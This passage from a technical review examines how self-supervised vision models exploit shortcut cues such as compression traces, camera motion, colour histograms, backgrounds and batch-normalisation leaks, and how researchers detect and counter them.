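It is less clear how much the combined pattern matters in real photographs. Cameras do more processing than these two steps, and resizing a photograph disturbs the filter pattern. Layouts can also be mirror images of each other, with one starting with red and green and another with green and red, so the cue would point in opposite directions in a collection with both.

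Edge artefacts probably mattered in real photographs. A network pretrained on ImageNet object classification detected reflections in Instagram photographs of people with 92% accuracy when given resized images, and its decisions often depended on the corners. A second network, given random crops, reached 80%. On Flickr photographs, which neither network had trained on, the first scored 57% and the second 59%, so the advantage of resizing did not carry over.

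The researchers also offer a way to look for such leaks before training. If $T$ is the transformation the network has to detect and $J$ is the processing, they compute

$$E_J(x) = J(T(x)) - T(J(x)),$$

the difference between transforming an image before processing and after it. If the difference is zero for every image, the processing does not reveal the transformation. If it is not zero, there may be a leak, although random cropping can still hide it, as it does for demosaicing alone. The same reasoning accounts for chromatic aberration in patch-position tasks, because moving a scene in front of the lens is not the same as moving the finished photograph.

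It also raises a doubt about rotation. Rotating a photograph by 180 degrees is the same as flipping it left-right and then top-bottom. The second flip does not change which colours a column contains, so rotation reverses the photograph's blocks in the same way as mirroring. Gidaris and colleagues present the lack of special preprocessing against trivial features as an advantage of their task. Rotating by right angles avoids new editing marks, but it leaves the camera's marks in place, along with any watermark or caption. Shrinking the photographs before training probably weakens the camera's marks.

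### Forward or backward

In *Learning and Using the Arrow of Time*, Wei, Lim and colleagues (2018) trained a network to tell whether a video clip was playing forward or backward. The task should require it to learn how water falls, how smoke spreads and how people move. The network received only optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the picture moves from one frame to the next.

A network trained to tell from optical flow whether a video was playing forward or backward was 98% accurate on UCF101, a collection of human-action clips. About 46% of these videos had black borders, which were not perfectly black after compression. Faint changes in the borders' brightness produced different flow when the video was played forward than when it was played backward. Setting the borders to zero reduced accuracy to 90%.

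The researchers then grouped the clips that the network classified most confidently. In some groups the camera consistently tilted down, and in others it zoomed in. People who film seem to prefer these movements to their opposites, so the camera's movement indicates the direction of time. On a subset of clips that software could stabilise, removing the camera motion lowered accuracy from 88% to 75%.

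They also suspected that the codec, the software that compresses video, might reveal the direction of time. H.264, a common codec, stores many frames as changes from other frames, often earlier ones, so compression has a direction. The researchers collected 16,900 shots that had never gone through this kind of compression, then compressed one copy of each in forward order and another in reverse. If the codec revealed the direction of time, a network trained on the copies compressed forward should have done badly on those compressed in reverse. Accuracy was between 58.1% and 59.1% for every combination of training and test set, including the originals. This is good evidence that the codec does not reveal the direction to networks that see only flow, but a network that sees the pixels might find traces that flow does not capture.

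Pre-training on playback direction raised the network's action-recognition accuracy on UCF101 after fine-tuning to 86.3%, compared with 79.3% from random weights. The pre-training clips had no black borders or camera motion, so the result does not show how much those cues would have harmed the features.

### Playback speed and frame order

The harm is easier to see in playback-speed tasks. *SpeedNet* (Benaim, Ephrat and colleagues, 2020) trained a network to distinguish clips at normal speed from clips at double speed, made by skipping frames. The network was meant to learn how fast people and objects naturally move. But skipping frames also changes the pattern of compression artefacts over time and can cause aliasing, in which fast motion looks jerky or distorted.

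They used three safeguards. They resized clips at random to blur compression artefacts, varied the speeds so that even "normal" clips often had some frames missing, and put the normal and fast versions of each clip in the same training batch. They tested the network on new clips from Kinetics, the dataset it had trained on, and on Need for Speed (NFS), 100 videos recorded at 240 frames per second.

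| Safeguards used in training | Accuracy on Kinetics (%) | Accuracy on NFS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9 | 57.4 |
| Random resizing | 90.0 | 57.7 |
| Random resizing and varied speeds | 88.2 | 59.3 |
| All three | 75.6 | 73.6 |

Without safeguards, the network was almost perfect on Kinetics and little better than guessing on NFS. The researchers made both NFS versions by dropping frames, keeping every tenth for normal speed and every twentieth for double speed, so missing frames no longer indicated the answer. The lower Kinetics score with safeguards is also more plausible, because nothing in a clip of a motionless scene shows its speed.

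Most of the improvement on NFS came with same-batch training, but it is unclear why. The researchers removed the safeguards one after another, so the table does not show how much same-batch training would help on its own. Gidaris et al. and Lin et al. also found that their networks did better when a batch contained every version of an image, but they did not test whether this reduced shortcuts.

Frame-order tasks have a related weakness. *Unsupervised Representation Learning by Sorting Sequences* (2017) trains a network to put shuffled frames in chronological order. *Shuffle and Learn* (2016) trains a network to judge whether three frames are in the correct order. It counts the reversed order as correct too, because a person with a cup may be picking it up or putting it down. This should stop the network from benefiting from cues to the direction of time, such as camera operators' preference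 for zooming in. But a steady zoom still reveals which frame belongs in the middle, because objects in that frame have an intermediate size, so the network could solve such clips without recognising any action.

### Sound and picture

In synchronisation tasks, the network has to determine how far a video's sound is ahead of or behind the picture. *Sparse in Space and Time* (Iashin, Xie and colleagues, 2022) used 21 offsets between minus 2 and plus 2 seconds. The network is meant to match events, such as a lion's roar and the opening of its mouth.

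Compression can let a model find the offset between sound and picture without matching their content. If compression traces in the picture reveal how far into the file the clip begins, and traces in the sound reveal the same for the audio, the model can subtract one time from the other. Chromatic aberration reveals patch positions in much the same way.

Iashin and colleagues tested for this leak directly by cutting clips at random from longer videos and training a simple network to predict each clip's starting time from 50 possibilities. The events in a clip should not reveal when it started, so accuracy should be about 2%, the level of random guessing. With an older codec, MPEG-4 Part 2, accuracy was well above that. In a widely used program, this codec stores a complete key frame every 12 frames by default and only changes in between, which produces a regular pattern. H.264 places its key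 frames less regularly and leaked much less, so the researchers recommend it. This agrees with the earlier finding that H.264 did not reveal playback direction.

A regular rhythm could also help with playback speed. Skipping every second frame would turn an interval of 12 frames into one of 6.

The audio also leaked the starting time. The researchers generated random noise, which contains no events, and saved it both without loss and in AAC, a common compressed format. A network could predict the starting time from the AAC files. The cause is unknown, but the leak was smaller at lower sampling rates, so they chose 16,000 samples per second as a compromise between reducing the leak and preserving sound quality.

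Converting a file to a better format does not remove the timing pattern left by the codec, so the test is most useful on the training files themselves. It can show that a timing cue is learnable, but not that a synchronisation network uses it.

### The same tasks in current video models

The experiments that exposed these leaks date from 2017 to 2022 and used networks much smaller than today's video models. Researchers have since used similar tasks to train and test newer models. *Tracing the Arrow of Time* (2026) adds questions about playback direction to the training of language models that take video, and *Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models* (2025) introduces a training method and a benchmark for the same task. *The Pulse of Motion* (2026) extends speed prediction to estimating a video's true frame rate from its visible motion. If the training clips for different rates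 are made by dropping frames, the traces found in SpeedNet could reappear.

One prompt in *Tracing the Arrow of Time* instructs the model to judge by physical and temporal consistency. This wording does not prevent a shortcut, because a correct answer based on a black border gets the same credit. A sensible explanation does not prove that the model avoided a shortcut either. In an example from *Cosmos-Reason1* (2025), a model's output gives powder pouring into a bowl, instead of rising out of it, as the reason a clip plays forward. Testing whether the powder determined the answer would require changing the suspected traces while keeping the powder the same.

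*YoCausal* (2026) uses a video generator's error in removing noise from a clip to test whether reversed clips are less expected than forward ones. It then takes the result for clips with a clear cause and effect, such as a hammer shattering a vase, and subtracts the result for clips without one, such as a car cruising. This control may help because a codec trace that affects both groups equally would largely cancel out.

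Another check is to test a model on clips of repetitive motion. In *Which Way Does Time Flow?* (2025), people identified the playback direction of such clips with only 61.1% accuracy, compared with at least 81.3% for other kinds of motion. A model that is nearly perfect on repetitive motion may be using recording or editing traces.

### Are human habits shortcuts?

Besides the black borders and key frames that recording and editing produce, some cues come from people's habits. Lin and colleagues found that their network used watches, which people usually wear on the left wrist, and shirt collars, which tend to button on the same side. In portraits it used the hair parting, and in a manual check about twice as many people parted their hair in one direction as in the other. Rotation prediction has a correct answer only because people usually photograph things upright.

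Not all habits can therefore count as shortcuts. It matters more what a network has to learn to use them. To use a watch as a cue, it has to recognise the watch and the arm it is on, which the task should teach it to do. A camera tilt moves the whole picture, so a network can detect it without recognising anything. If the tilt reveals whether a video is playing forwards or backwards, the network has less reason to learn how things fall. It is reasonable to call the tilt a shortcut, even though a person chose to move the camera.

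Text is a harder case because it is part of the scene, and Lin and colleagues suggest that detecting reflections could help train text detectors without labels. But text was such a strong cue that it seemed to mask the others. When they removed images with text from both training and testing, accuracy fell from 80% to 74%, and the remaining cues became easier to find. For an encoder meant to recognise clothes and people, text could be a shortcut even though it is informative.

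The distinction also affects how much data a remedy discards. Setting a black border to zero loses nothing of the scene, but removing camera motion can mean discarding the video. After removing borders and stabilising the camera, Wei and colleagues kept about 147,000 of 1.7 million Flickr videos and 58,000 of 266,000 Kinetics videos.

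## Colour, background and batch cues in contrastive learning

A view-matching network has to recognise that two crops come from the same photograph, so it can use anything the crops share, including the colour of the light or the grass behind a dog. Some networks have also used a cue that comes from one of their own layers rather than from the photographs.

### Two views and many negatives

*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR. At each training step, SimCLR takes a batch of $N$ photographs and makes two views of each by taking a random crop, resizing it, distorting its colours and blurring it. A small network, the projection head, turns the encoder's features for each view into a shorter vector $z$. Two views of the same photograph are a positive pair, and the other $2(N-1)$ views in the batch are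 negatives.

For a view $i$ and its partner $j$, the loss is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\text{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

Here $\text{sim}$ is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The sum runs over all $2N$ views except $i$. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive constant, and a smaller value magnifies differences in similarity. The fraction is the probability that the network assigns to the correct partner, so the loss is low when the network can pick the partner out of the batch. Researchers call this type of loss InfoNCE. After training, they discard the projection head and keep the encoder.

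With 4,096 photographs, each view has 8,191 possible partners. If all of them are equally similar, the loss is $\ln 8191$, or about 9.0. If the true partner has a similarity of 0.9 and the rest have 0, a temperature of 0.1 gives the partner a probability of about one half, and the loss falls to 0.7. The formula doesn't depend on what the vectors describe, so any property can lower the loss if it is similar in two views of one photograph and different in other photographs.

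MoCo, another contrastive method, compares each view (the query) with its partner (the positive key) and with a queue of negatives from earlier batches. Ryali, Schwab and Morcos (2021) used a queue of 65,536 negatives in *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations*.

BYOL, like DINO, uses self-distillation. The student network receives one view of a photograph and predicts the teacher network's output for another view, and the teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's. These losses don't push different photographs apart, so a cue that doesn't identify the photograph still helps the student match the teacher if it can be predicted from one view to the other, as colour and background can.

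### The colour histogram

Two crops of one photograph usually contain a similar mix of colours, even when they don't overlap. Chen and colleagues showed that histograms, which count how many pixels have each value, were enough to tell photographs apart. They conjectured that a network trained only with random cropping could match crops by their histograms and learn little about objects.

*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen et al., 2020) compared networks trained with single image alterations and with pairs of them. No single alteration, including cropping, gave good features, even though the networks identified the positive pairs almost perfectly. Combining alterations made the matching harder and the features much better, and cropping with colour distortion stood out. Cui, Wen and Wang (2025), in *An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised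 Contrastive Learning*, quote ImageNet probe accuracies of 56.3% for this combination and 18.8% for colour distortion alone.

The 18.8% result with colour distortion alone shows that colour is not the only easy solution. In that test, both views showed the same region of the photograph, so the network could probably match edges and textures at the same positions. Both figures are lower than they would be in normal training because the experiment altered only one of the two views.

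Chen and colleagues then varied the strength of the colour distortion in both SimCLR and a network trained with labels, and measured accuracy on ImageNet.

| Strength of colour distortion | SimCLR, probe (%) | Supervised network (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 59.6 | 77.0 |
| 1/4 | 61.0 | 76.7 |
| 1/2 | 62.6 | 76.5 |
| 1 | 63.2 | 75.7 |

Colour distortion removes the same information from the inputs of SimCLR and the supervised network, but only SimCLR improves, as expected if colour is a shortcut in the contrastive task. SimCLR has to identify individual photographs, and a colour histogram is enough to do that, but it is much less useful for telling whether a photograph shows a dog or a cat. The supervised network therefore has less to gain when the histogram is distorted. Its decline is partly due to insufficient training, since training longer recovers about half a point with the stronger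 distortions.

The table leaves out the most informative case, training with no colour distortion. *Planckian Jitter* (Zini, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2022) reports this case for SimSiam, a simpler relative of BYOL that also has no negatives. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, probe accuracy was 41.93% without colour distortion and 59.93% with the usual kind. The colour cue therefore also affects losses without negatives.

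Nearly all of that gain depended on randomly converting some views to greyscale. Without this step, random changes of hue, saturation, brightness and contrast gave 41.96%, the same as no distortion. This may be because a change of hue shifts all the colours in a view together, so a network can still match their number and proportions. The researchers did not test greyscale alone, so it may work only alongside the other changes.

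### What colour distortion costs

An encoder that has to match a red view of a flower with a blue one learns to ignore the flower's colour. In Zini and colleagues' experiments, the usual colour distortion left far fewer colour-sensitive units in the encoder's last layer and lowered accuracy on Flowers-102, a dataset of flower species, from 36.47% to 30.00%.

Their alternative, Planckian jitter, imitates changes in lighting. It picks a temperature between 3,000 and 15,000 kelvin and uses Planck's law to calculate the colour of light an ideal glowing body gives off at that temperature. It multiplies the image's red, green and blue channels by that colour, then varies brightness and contrast. This makes the picture warmer or cooler without turning a red flower green.

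| Colour treatment in training | CIFAR-100 (%) | Flowers-102 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.93 | 36.47 |
| Usual distortion | 59.93 | 30.00 |
| Planckian jitter | 47.31 | 42.75 |
| Features from both encoders joined | 63.54 | 51.66 |

Planckian jitter keeps more of the information needed to classify flowers, but it also leaves more of the shortcut in place, which probably explains the lower score on CIFAR-100. Joining the features of an encoder trained with Planckian jitter and one trained with the usual distortion avoids having to choose between them, but requires training two encoders. On a dataset of bird species, this mixed pair scored 60.70%, compared with 56.16% for two encoders trained with the usual distortion and 54.52% for one.

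The bird scores come from encoders trained on ImageNet at 224 by 224 pixels, where the usual distortion was less consistently harmful. Planckian jitter was better for birds (56.28%) and textures (77.42% compared with 71.44%), but the usual distortion was better for flowers (93.16% compared with 90.29%). Zini and colleagues suggest that a larger image shows enough shape and texture to identify a flower without its colour. If so, the distortion does less harm on ordinary photographs than on images of 32 by 32 pixels.

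Cui and colleagues treat the strength of distortion as a compromise between two distances in feature space. The first is the distance between the most similar versions of two images from the same class. Stronger distortion shrinks it, because a red car and a blue car can then look alike. The second is the largest distance between two versions of one image, which stronger distortion increases. They derive an upper limit on a simple classifier's error that grows with both distances and with the contrastive loss. On CIFAR-100, the settings with the smallest sum of the two distances also gave the best probe accuracy.

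The 2025 experiments still used random crops, colour jitter and greyscale, with SimCLR's training set-up and a small ResNet-18. The compromise also depends on how the later task defines its classes. Making red and blue cars look alike does not help if the task is to tell them apart.

### Colour dependence after the remedy

Contrastive encoders may group images by colour even when trained with colour distortion. *The Influences of Color and Shape Features in Visual Contrastive Learning* (Zhuang, 2023) compared MoCo, SimCLR and SimSiam with a supervised network on CIFAR-10. The three self-supervised models made the same mistake on 384 test images, and the supervised network classified 265 of these correctly. One was a brown plane that all three labelled a horse.

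For each of the 265 images, Zhuang found the four nearest neighbours in each model's feature space and compared their hue histograms with the image's using earth mover's distance, which reflects how much of one histogram has to move, and how far, to turn it into the other. The self-supervised models' neighbours were closer in colour, with an average distance of 27.0 for MoCo, 28.6 for SimCLR and 28.9 for SimSiam, compared with 33.2 for the supervised network.

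This is weak evidence about the encoders in general, because Zhuang chose images on which the self-supervised models had failed and the supervised one had not. That selection will include mistakes caused by colour even if they are only a few of the self-supervised models' mistakes. A random sample of test images would give a fairer comparison.

Zhuang's tests on altered images suggest the opposite. Converting the test images to greyscale lowered the self-supervised models' accuracy by 3.4 to 4.4 percentage points and the supervised network's by 5.4. Colour jitter lowered the self-supervised models' accuracy by 0.4 to 1.2 points and the supervised network's by 2.2. Both findings can be true, because colour may affect which images lie close together without determining how most of them are classified. Which images lie close together matters more when an encoder is used to search for similar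 images.

### When two crops share only the background

Colour distortion does not change what a crop shows. Purushwalkam and Gupta (2020), in *Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, point out that one crop of a room may contain a chair and another a table. The loss then rewards the encoder for giving chairs and tables similar features, although the two crops have only the room in common. They argue that ImageNet hides this problem because most of its photographs show a single object near the centre, so two crops usually contain parts of the same thing.

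They trained one model with MoCo v2, an improved version of MoCo, on 118,000 photographs from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes. They trained another on 118,000 single objects cut out of COCO photographs, and a third on a similar number of ImageNet photographs. They then tested classification on whole Pascal VOC photographs and on objects cut out of them, scoring the results by mean average precision.

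| Training images | Whole Pascal photographs | Cut-out Pascal objects |
|---|---|---|
| COCO scenes | 64.39 | 71.94 |
| COCO objects | 59.6 | 75.29 |
| ImageNet sample | 62.32 | 73.85 |

Training on scenes gave the best result on whole photographs, where the background and neighbouring objects help to predict the answer, but the worst on isolated objects. A standard benchmark could therefore hide this weakness. However, the cut-out objects also contain fewer pixels and less variety, which may be why the model trained on them did badly on whole photographs.

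The model trained on objects may also have done well on cut-out objects because they looked like its training images. To check this, Purushwalkam and Gupta compared the models on whole photographs that contained either a table or a chair but not both. The model trained on objects was still ahead, by 74.92 to 73.64, but the gap was 1.3 points instead of 3.4, so the resemblance could explain part of the original difference.

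Random cropping also has a benefit. It makes the encoder match parts of an object with the whole, which should help it recognise partly hidden objects. On a measure of how stable features are when something covers an object, MoCo v2 scored 84.19 and a supervised network scored 80.89. MoCo v2 did worse on changes of viewpoint, scoring 85.15 to the supervised network's 89.54.

To make both views more likely to show the same object, Purushwalkam and Gupta took them from different moments of a video and tracked regions from frame to frame. The score on cut-out objects rose from 70.91 after training on separate frames to 72.17 with pairs of frames, and to 75.86 with tracked regions added.

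### Replacing the background

Ryali and colleagues used a saliency detector, which marks the most prominent objects in a photograph, to separate foreground from background without human labels. In some training views, they then replaced the background with plain grey or with the background of another photograph. Because MoCo v2 uses negatives, they could also add a negative with the query's background but a different foreground. A network that matches backgrounds would mistake this negative for the query's partner.

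The evaluation used ImageNet and ImageNet-9, a set of nine broad classes with altered backgrounds. One version of ImageNet-9 places every object on a background from the wrong class. The background gap is the difference in accuracy between objects pasted onto backgrounds from their own class and those pasted onto random backgrounds. Pasting leaves marks in both cases, so the gap mainly reflects the class information in the background. Each table cell gives the result before and after the change in training. SwAV, the third method, predicts which cluster another view of the same image belongs to.

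| Method and change | ImageNet (%) | Wrong background (%) | Background gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2, with matched negative | 67.7 → 69.5 | 67.0 → 82.2 | 11.1 → 3.8 |
| BYOL, random backgrounds | 72.7 → 73.9 | 77.6 → 84.0 | 6.6 → 4.6 |
| SwAV, random backgrounds | 72.2 → 73.4 | 69.0 → 74.4 | 10.9 → 9.3 |

The gains on ImageNet are small, as expected, since the background there usually matches the object. The gains on images with the wrong background are much larger, so an auditor who measured only ordinary accuracy would miss most of the effect.

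A self-supervised encoder can depend on the background less than a supervised one. BYOL's gap was 6.6 points after 300 passes through the data, compared with 7.3 for the supervised network. But when Ryali and colleagues trained BYOL for 1,000 passes, its gap grew to 9.1. SwAV's gap also grew slightly with longer training, while MoCo v2's shrank slightly, so training longer does not reliably reduce dependence on the background.

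A further experiment with MoCo v2 shows why the matched negative helps. Grey backgrounds in the queries alone gave 67.8% on ImageNet, practically the same as no change. When the positive keys and negatives could have grey backgrounds too, accuracy rose to 69.3%. A grey background then no longer distinguished a query's partner from its negatives, so the network had to use the foreground. Random backgrounds in both the query and its partner gave 69.1%, and adding the matched negative raised this to 69.7%. (These runs used a more accurate saliency detector that had learned from human labels.)

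The same background changes barely helped networks that don't compare views. Supervised accuracy rose from 76.4% to at most 76.6%, and a rotation-prediction network's accuracy stayed at 36.1% or fell. Ryali and colleagues suspect that replacing backgrounds helps mainly when a network could use the background to judge whether two images belong together. Colour distortion similarly helped SimCLR more than it helped supervised training.

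### Leaks through batch normalisation

The last cue comes from batch normalisation, the layer that Van Hoorick and Vondrick suspected of leaking information between patches. In standard ResNets it rescales each value $x$ as follows:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x - \mu_B}{\sigma_B}$$

Here $\mu_B$ and $\sigma_B$ are the mean and standard deviation over the batch.

Large training runs divide each batch among many processors, and each processor normally calculates its own mean and standard deviation for batch normalisation. Ryali and colleagues, for instance, trained MoCo v2 on batches of 1,024 photographs spread over 32 processors, with 32 photographs on each. Without a safeguard, a query and its positive key would be normalised alongside views of the same 31 other photographs. Both would carry traces of that group's statistics, whereas the negatives in the queue would carry traces of other groups'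 statistics. The network could identify the positive key by matching these traces, without using the content of the photographs.

*Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (2019), which introduced MoCo, reports that batch normalisation kept the model from learning good features, possibly because it leaked information between images in a batch. To prevent this, MoCo shuffles the keys before distributing them among the processors and restores their order after encoding, while the queries keep their original order. Batch normalisation then uses statistics from different groups of images for a query and its positive key.

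SimCLR runs both views of a photograph on the same processor, which creates a similar leak. Chen and colleagues write that the leak can improve accuracy on the contrastive task without improving the features, the same warning sign as in the jigsaw experiments. They solved the problem by calculating the mean and standard deviation over all processors together, so that every view in the batch shares them. *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm* (2021) describes two other remedies. One is layer normalisation, which rescales each image using only its own values. The other applies to methods with a teacher network, which can use running averages from earlier batches instead of the current batch's statistics.

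Batch normalisation may also have helped some methods to work. Imbue's *Understanding self-supervised and contrastive learning with "Bootstrap Your Own Latent" (BYOL)* (August 2020) reported that BYOL often did no better than random without it. Imbue suggested that batch normalisation compares each image with the rest of the batch, and so provides a hidden form of the contrast that BYOL's loss leaves out. However, this was an early reproduction of a new method, and BYOL may instead have failed because deep networks can be hard to train without normalisation, for reasons unrelated to contrast.

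Information leakage between images through batch normalisation is now mostly a problem of older, ResNet-based encoders. Vision transformers normally use layer normalisation, which passes no information between images, but the leak can still occur if the training recipe keeps batch normalisation in an added part such as the projection head. An auditor has to check for it by reading the training code or retraining with the batches shuffled, because it can't be seen in the photographs.

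## How an easy cue keeps a contrastive model from learning a harder one

In contrastive learning, colour, background and batch statistics do most of their harm by keeping the network from learning other features. Once one feature shared by both views is enough to pick an image's partner out of the batch, learning a second lowers the InfoNCE loss very little. *Feature suppression* is the failure to learn one feature because another already makes the training loss low.

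### A ten-bit code

Suppose each of the 1,024 images in a batch carries a random ten-bit code that appears in both of its views. The encoder has to find an image's second view among 1,024 candidates, one from each image. If it rates all the candidates as equally similar, the loss is ln 1024, or about 6.9.

Ten bits allow 1,024 different codes, so on average about one other image in the batch has the same code by chance. An encoder that reads only the code can give these images identical features and keep all the others far away. If the temperature is low enough for only the most similar candidates to matter, the loss for an image is

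$$\ln(1 + K),$$

where $K$ is the number of other images with its code. When $K$ is 1, this is ln 2, or about 0.7. The average over the batch is about 0.57, because 37% of the images have a code to themselves and a loss close to zero.

The encoder can use the code to remove more than 90% of the loss without learning anything about the pictures. The remaining loss comes from images that share a code by chance, and only these images still train the encoder to recognize what the pictures show. With a 15-bit code, only about 3% of the images share their code with another, and the loss falls to about 0.02.

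A larger dataset does not change these figures, because the loss compares an image only with others in its batch. By contrast, in the supervised theory of Marty and colleagues, more data can make a harder rule worth learning. A larger batch contains more shared codes, but it has to double in size for every extra bit. Chen, Luo and Li (2020) point out in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* that 30 bits would require a batch of more than a billion images.

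### Random bits and overlaid digits

Chen, Luo and Li tested the idea by adding such codes to real images. Each bit was stored as an extra channel alongside red, green and blue, with the same value at every pixel. They applied SimCLR's usual augmentations only to the colour channels, so the code was identical in both views.

Adding a few bits sharply lowered probe accuracy on MNIST handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Before the code reached 15 bits, the encoder's features were as poor as if it had ignored the colour channels. This also happened with larger batches, with MoCo's queue of negatives, and with other contrastive losses that spread the features over a cube or a normal distribution instead of a sphere. Lowering the temperature helped slightly, but it worsened the features when no bits were added.

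The bits did much less damage to a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short description and reconstructs the image from it. A likely reason is that random bits contain no information about the other pixels, so a network that learned only the bits would still reconstruct the image badly.

In a second experiment, the researchers overlaid each ImageNet photograph with nine copies of a handwritten digit and varied how many different digit images they used. With more digit images, fewer photographs in a batch share the same one, so the digit identifies the photograph better. As the number increased, a probe recognised digits more accurately and ImageNet objects much less accurately. A network trained with ImageNet labels lost almost no accuracy, so the digits had not hidden the objects. Batch size again made little difference, and the depth of the projection head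 also mattered little.

The third experiment used images of two handwritten digits on an empty 112-by-112-pixel canvas, with no artificial code. One digit always measured 20 by 20 pixels, and the other ranged from that size up to 80 by 80. The table gives probe accuracy for the fixed-size digit.

| Size of the other digit | SimCLR, temperature 0.2 (%) | SimCLR, temperature 0.05 (%) | Supervised (%) |
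|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 20 | 98.7 | 97.8 | 99.1 |
| 40 × 40 | 98.3 | 96.2 | 99.2 |
| 50 × 50 | 87.5 | 96.5 | 99.2 |
| 60 × 60 | 24.9 | 88.5 | 99.1 |
| 80 × 80 | 20.3 | 39.9 | 99.0 |

A probe on an untrained network scored about 16.5%, so at the higher temperature SimCLR learned almost nothing about the small digit once the other was three times as wide. Its accuracy on the larger digit never fell below 97%. The small digit stayed the same size throughout, so random crops that leave it out of a view cannot explain the decline in accuracy on it. When all the digits were the same size, SimCLR scored 98.9% whether it was trained on images with one digit or eight, so the number of objects does not explain the decline either.

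Chen, Luo and Li acknowledge that these datasets are deliberately artificial. Random bits are also close to the worst possible cue, because they are easy to detect, unaffected by the alterations and unrelated to the picture. The result with two digits is a better guide to what happens with photographs, where a large object often appears beside a small one.

### Why a low loss is not enough

Suppression could simply mean that training stopped too early, before the encoder reached the lowest possible loss. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, proved that this need not be the cause. With a very large number of negatives, and leaving out constants, the InfoNCE loss for an encoder $f$ becomes

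$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{2\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) - f(x^+)\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\log \mathbb{E}\, e^{f(x^+)^{\top} f(x^-)/\tau},$$

where $x$ and $x^+$ are views of the same image and $x^-$ is a view of another. The first term is smallest when the two views have identical features. The second is smallest when the features of different images spread evenly over a sphere.

Neither term depends on which property of the image produces the spread. If colours were distributed evenly over a sphere, an encoder that recorded only colour would reach the minimum loss, and the same is true of shape. Robinson and colleagues proved that, when every feature is independent and evenly distributed in this way, some encoders with the minimum loss distinguish a given feature and others suppress it.

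Real features rarely meet this condition. Ten colours, for example, can't fill a sphere, so an encoder that also recorded shape would have a lower loss. The same is true of the ten-bit code. The proof therefore shows that an encoder can suppress a feature and still reach a perfect loss, but not that suppression never raises the loss.

To see whether the loss predicts what encoders learn in practice, the researchers trained 33 encoders with different settings on Trifeature, Hermann and Lampinen's dataset of images of shapes in ten colours and ten textures. Encoders with a lower loss tended to be better at recognising colour but worse at recognising shape and texture. Likewise, among seven encoders trained on photographs with overlaid digits, those with a lower loss tended to be better at recognising digits but worse at recognising objects. The encoders' settings differed, so the loss itself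 may not have caused these differences. But an auditor who chose the encoder with the lowest loss would often have chosen the one with the worst shape features.

### Temperature and hard negatives

A hard negative is a view of another image that the encoder embeds close to the current one. Lowering the temperature gives such negatives more weight in the loss. Robinson and colleagues also used a sampling method that picks them more often.

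On Trifeature, encoders trained with a high temperature or easier negatives represented colour well but shape and texture badly. Lowering the temperature or using harder negatives improved shape and texture but made colour worse. This agrees with the two-digit experiment, where encoders trained at a temperature of 0.05 could still represent the small digit beside a larger neighbour than those trained at higher temperatures could.

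The researchers explain the trade-off with a second proof, which also assumes evenly distributed features. If an image, its partner and all the negatives have the same colour, colour cannot help to identify the partner, and any encoder that minimises the loss suppresses it. Hard negatives come close to this situation because, for an encoder that relies on colour, they are mostly images of the same colour. The encoder then has to identify the partner by something else, but it also gains little from representing colour.

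Ryali and colleagues used negatives with matched backgrounds, which work the same way. Such negatives are useful when an auditor knows the cue and is willing to lose it, but less so when the later task needs both features, such as a bird's colour and shape.

*Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026), a paper on audio, extends the point from individual negatives to whole batches. It argues that the make-up of a batch determines which attribute a contrastive model learns, not just how quickly it learns. For photographs, this would mean that a batch of only dogs teaches different features from a batch of mixed animals, even if the full dataset is the same.

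### Implicit feature modification

Robinson and colleagues developed implicit feature modification to help an encoder learn new features without losing the old ones. The method changes the encoder's output vectors instead of the images. For each view, it moves the partner's vector a distance $\varepsilon$ away from the view's own vector and moves every negative the same distance toward it. Training then minimises the average of the ordinary loss and the loss after these changes. The ordinary loss preserves the features the encoder already uses, while the modified loss should encourage it to find more.

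The modified loss needs no extra pass through the network. If $s^+$ is the view's similarity to its partner and $s_i^-$ its similarity to negative $i$, it is

$$\ell_\varepsilon = -\log \frac{e^{(s^+ - \varepsilon)/\tau}}{e^{(s^+ - \varepsilon)/\tau} + \sum_i e^{(s_i^- + \varepsilon)/\tau}}.$$

In the earlier SimCLR example, the partner's similarity was 0.9 and the ordinary loss was about 0.7. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the modified loss is about 2.1, so a match that was nearly good enough now produces a large loss.

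In effect, the partner has to be more similar than the negatives by an extra margin of $2\varepsilon$. A cue that makes partners identical and almost all other images very different, such as a 15-bit code, could provide much of that margin by itself. The method therefore seems more promising against cues that only partly separate images.

On Trifeature, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the method improved probe accuracy for colour, shape and texture at all three temperatures tested. This is the best evidence that it reduces suppression, because changing the temperature alone had improved some features at the expense of others. The gains on ordinary photographs were small. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, MoCo v2's accuracy rose from 80.4% to between 80.7% and 81.1%, depending on $\varepsilon$.

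Results on lung scans were mixed. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the features explained 61.5% of the variation in one measure of lung function, up from 56.6% for the baseline. But the share of patients whose emphysema grade the probe predicted to within one step fell from 81.8% to 80.6%. With $\varepsilon = 1$, that share rose to 82.9%, but the features explained only 58.3% of the variation in lung function. No value of $\varepsilon$ beat the baseline on every outcome, so the choice of $\varepsilon$ still favours some features over others.

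### Which feature wins

If several encoders reach the lowest loss, something other than the loss must determine which one training finds. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (Xue, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to a preference for simple solutions. Its theory covers a linear model, $f(x) = Wx + b$, which reduces each image to $p$ numbers, under the spectral contrastive loss. This loss rewards similar features for two views of an image and penalises the squared similarity of features from different images. Among all models with the lowest loss, the theory selects the one with the smallest weights, or minimum norm.

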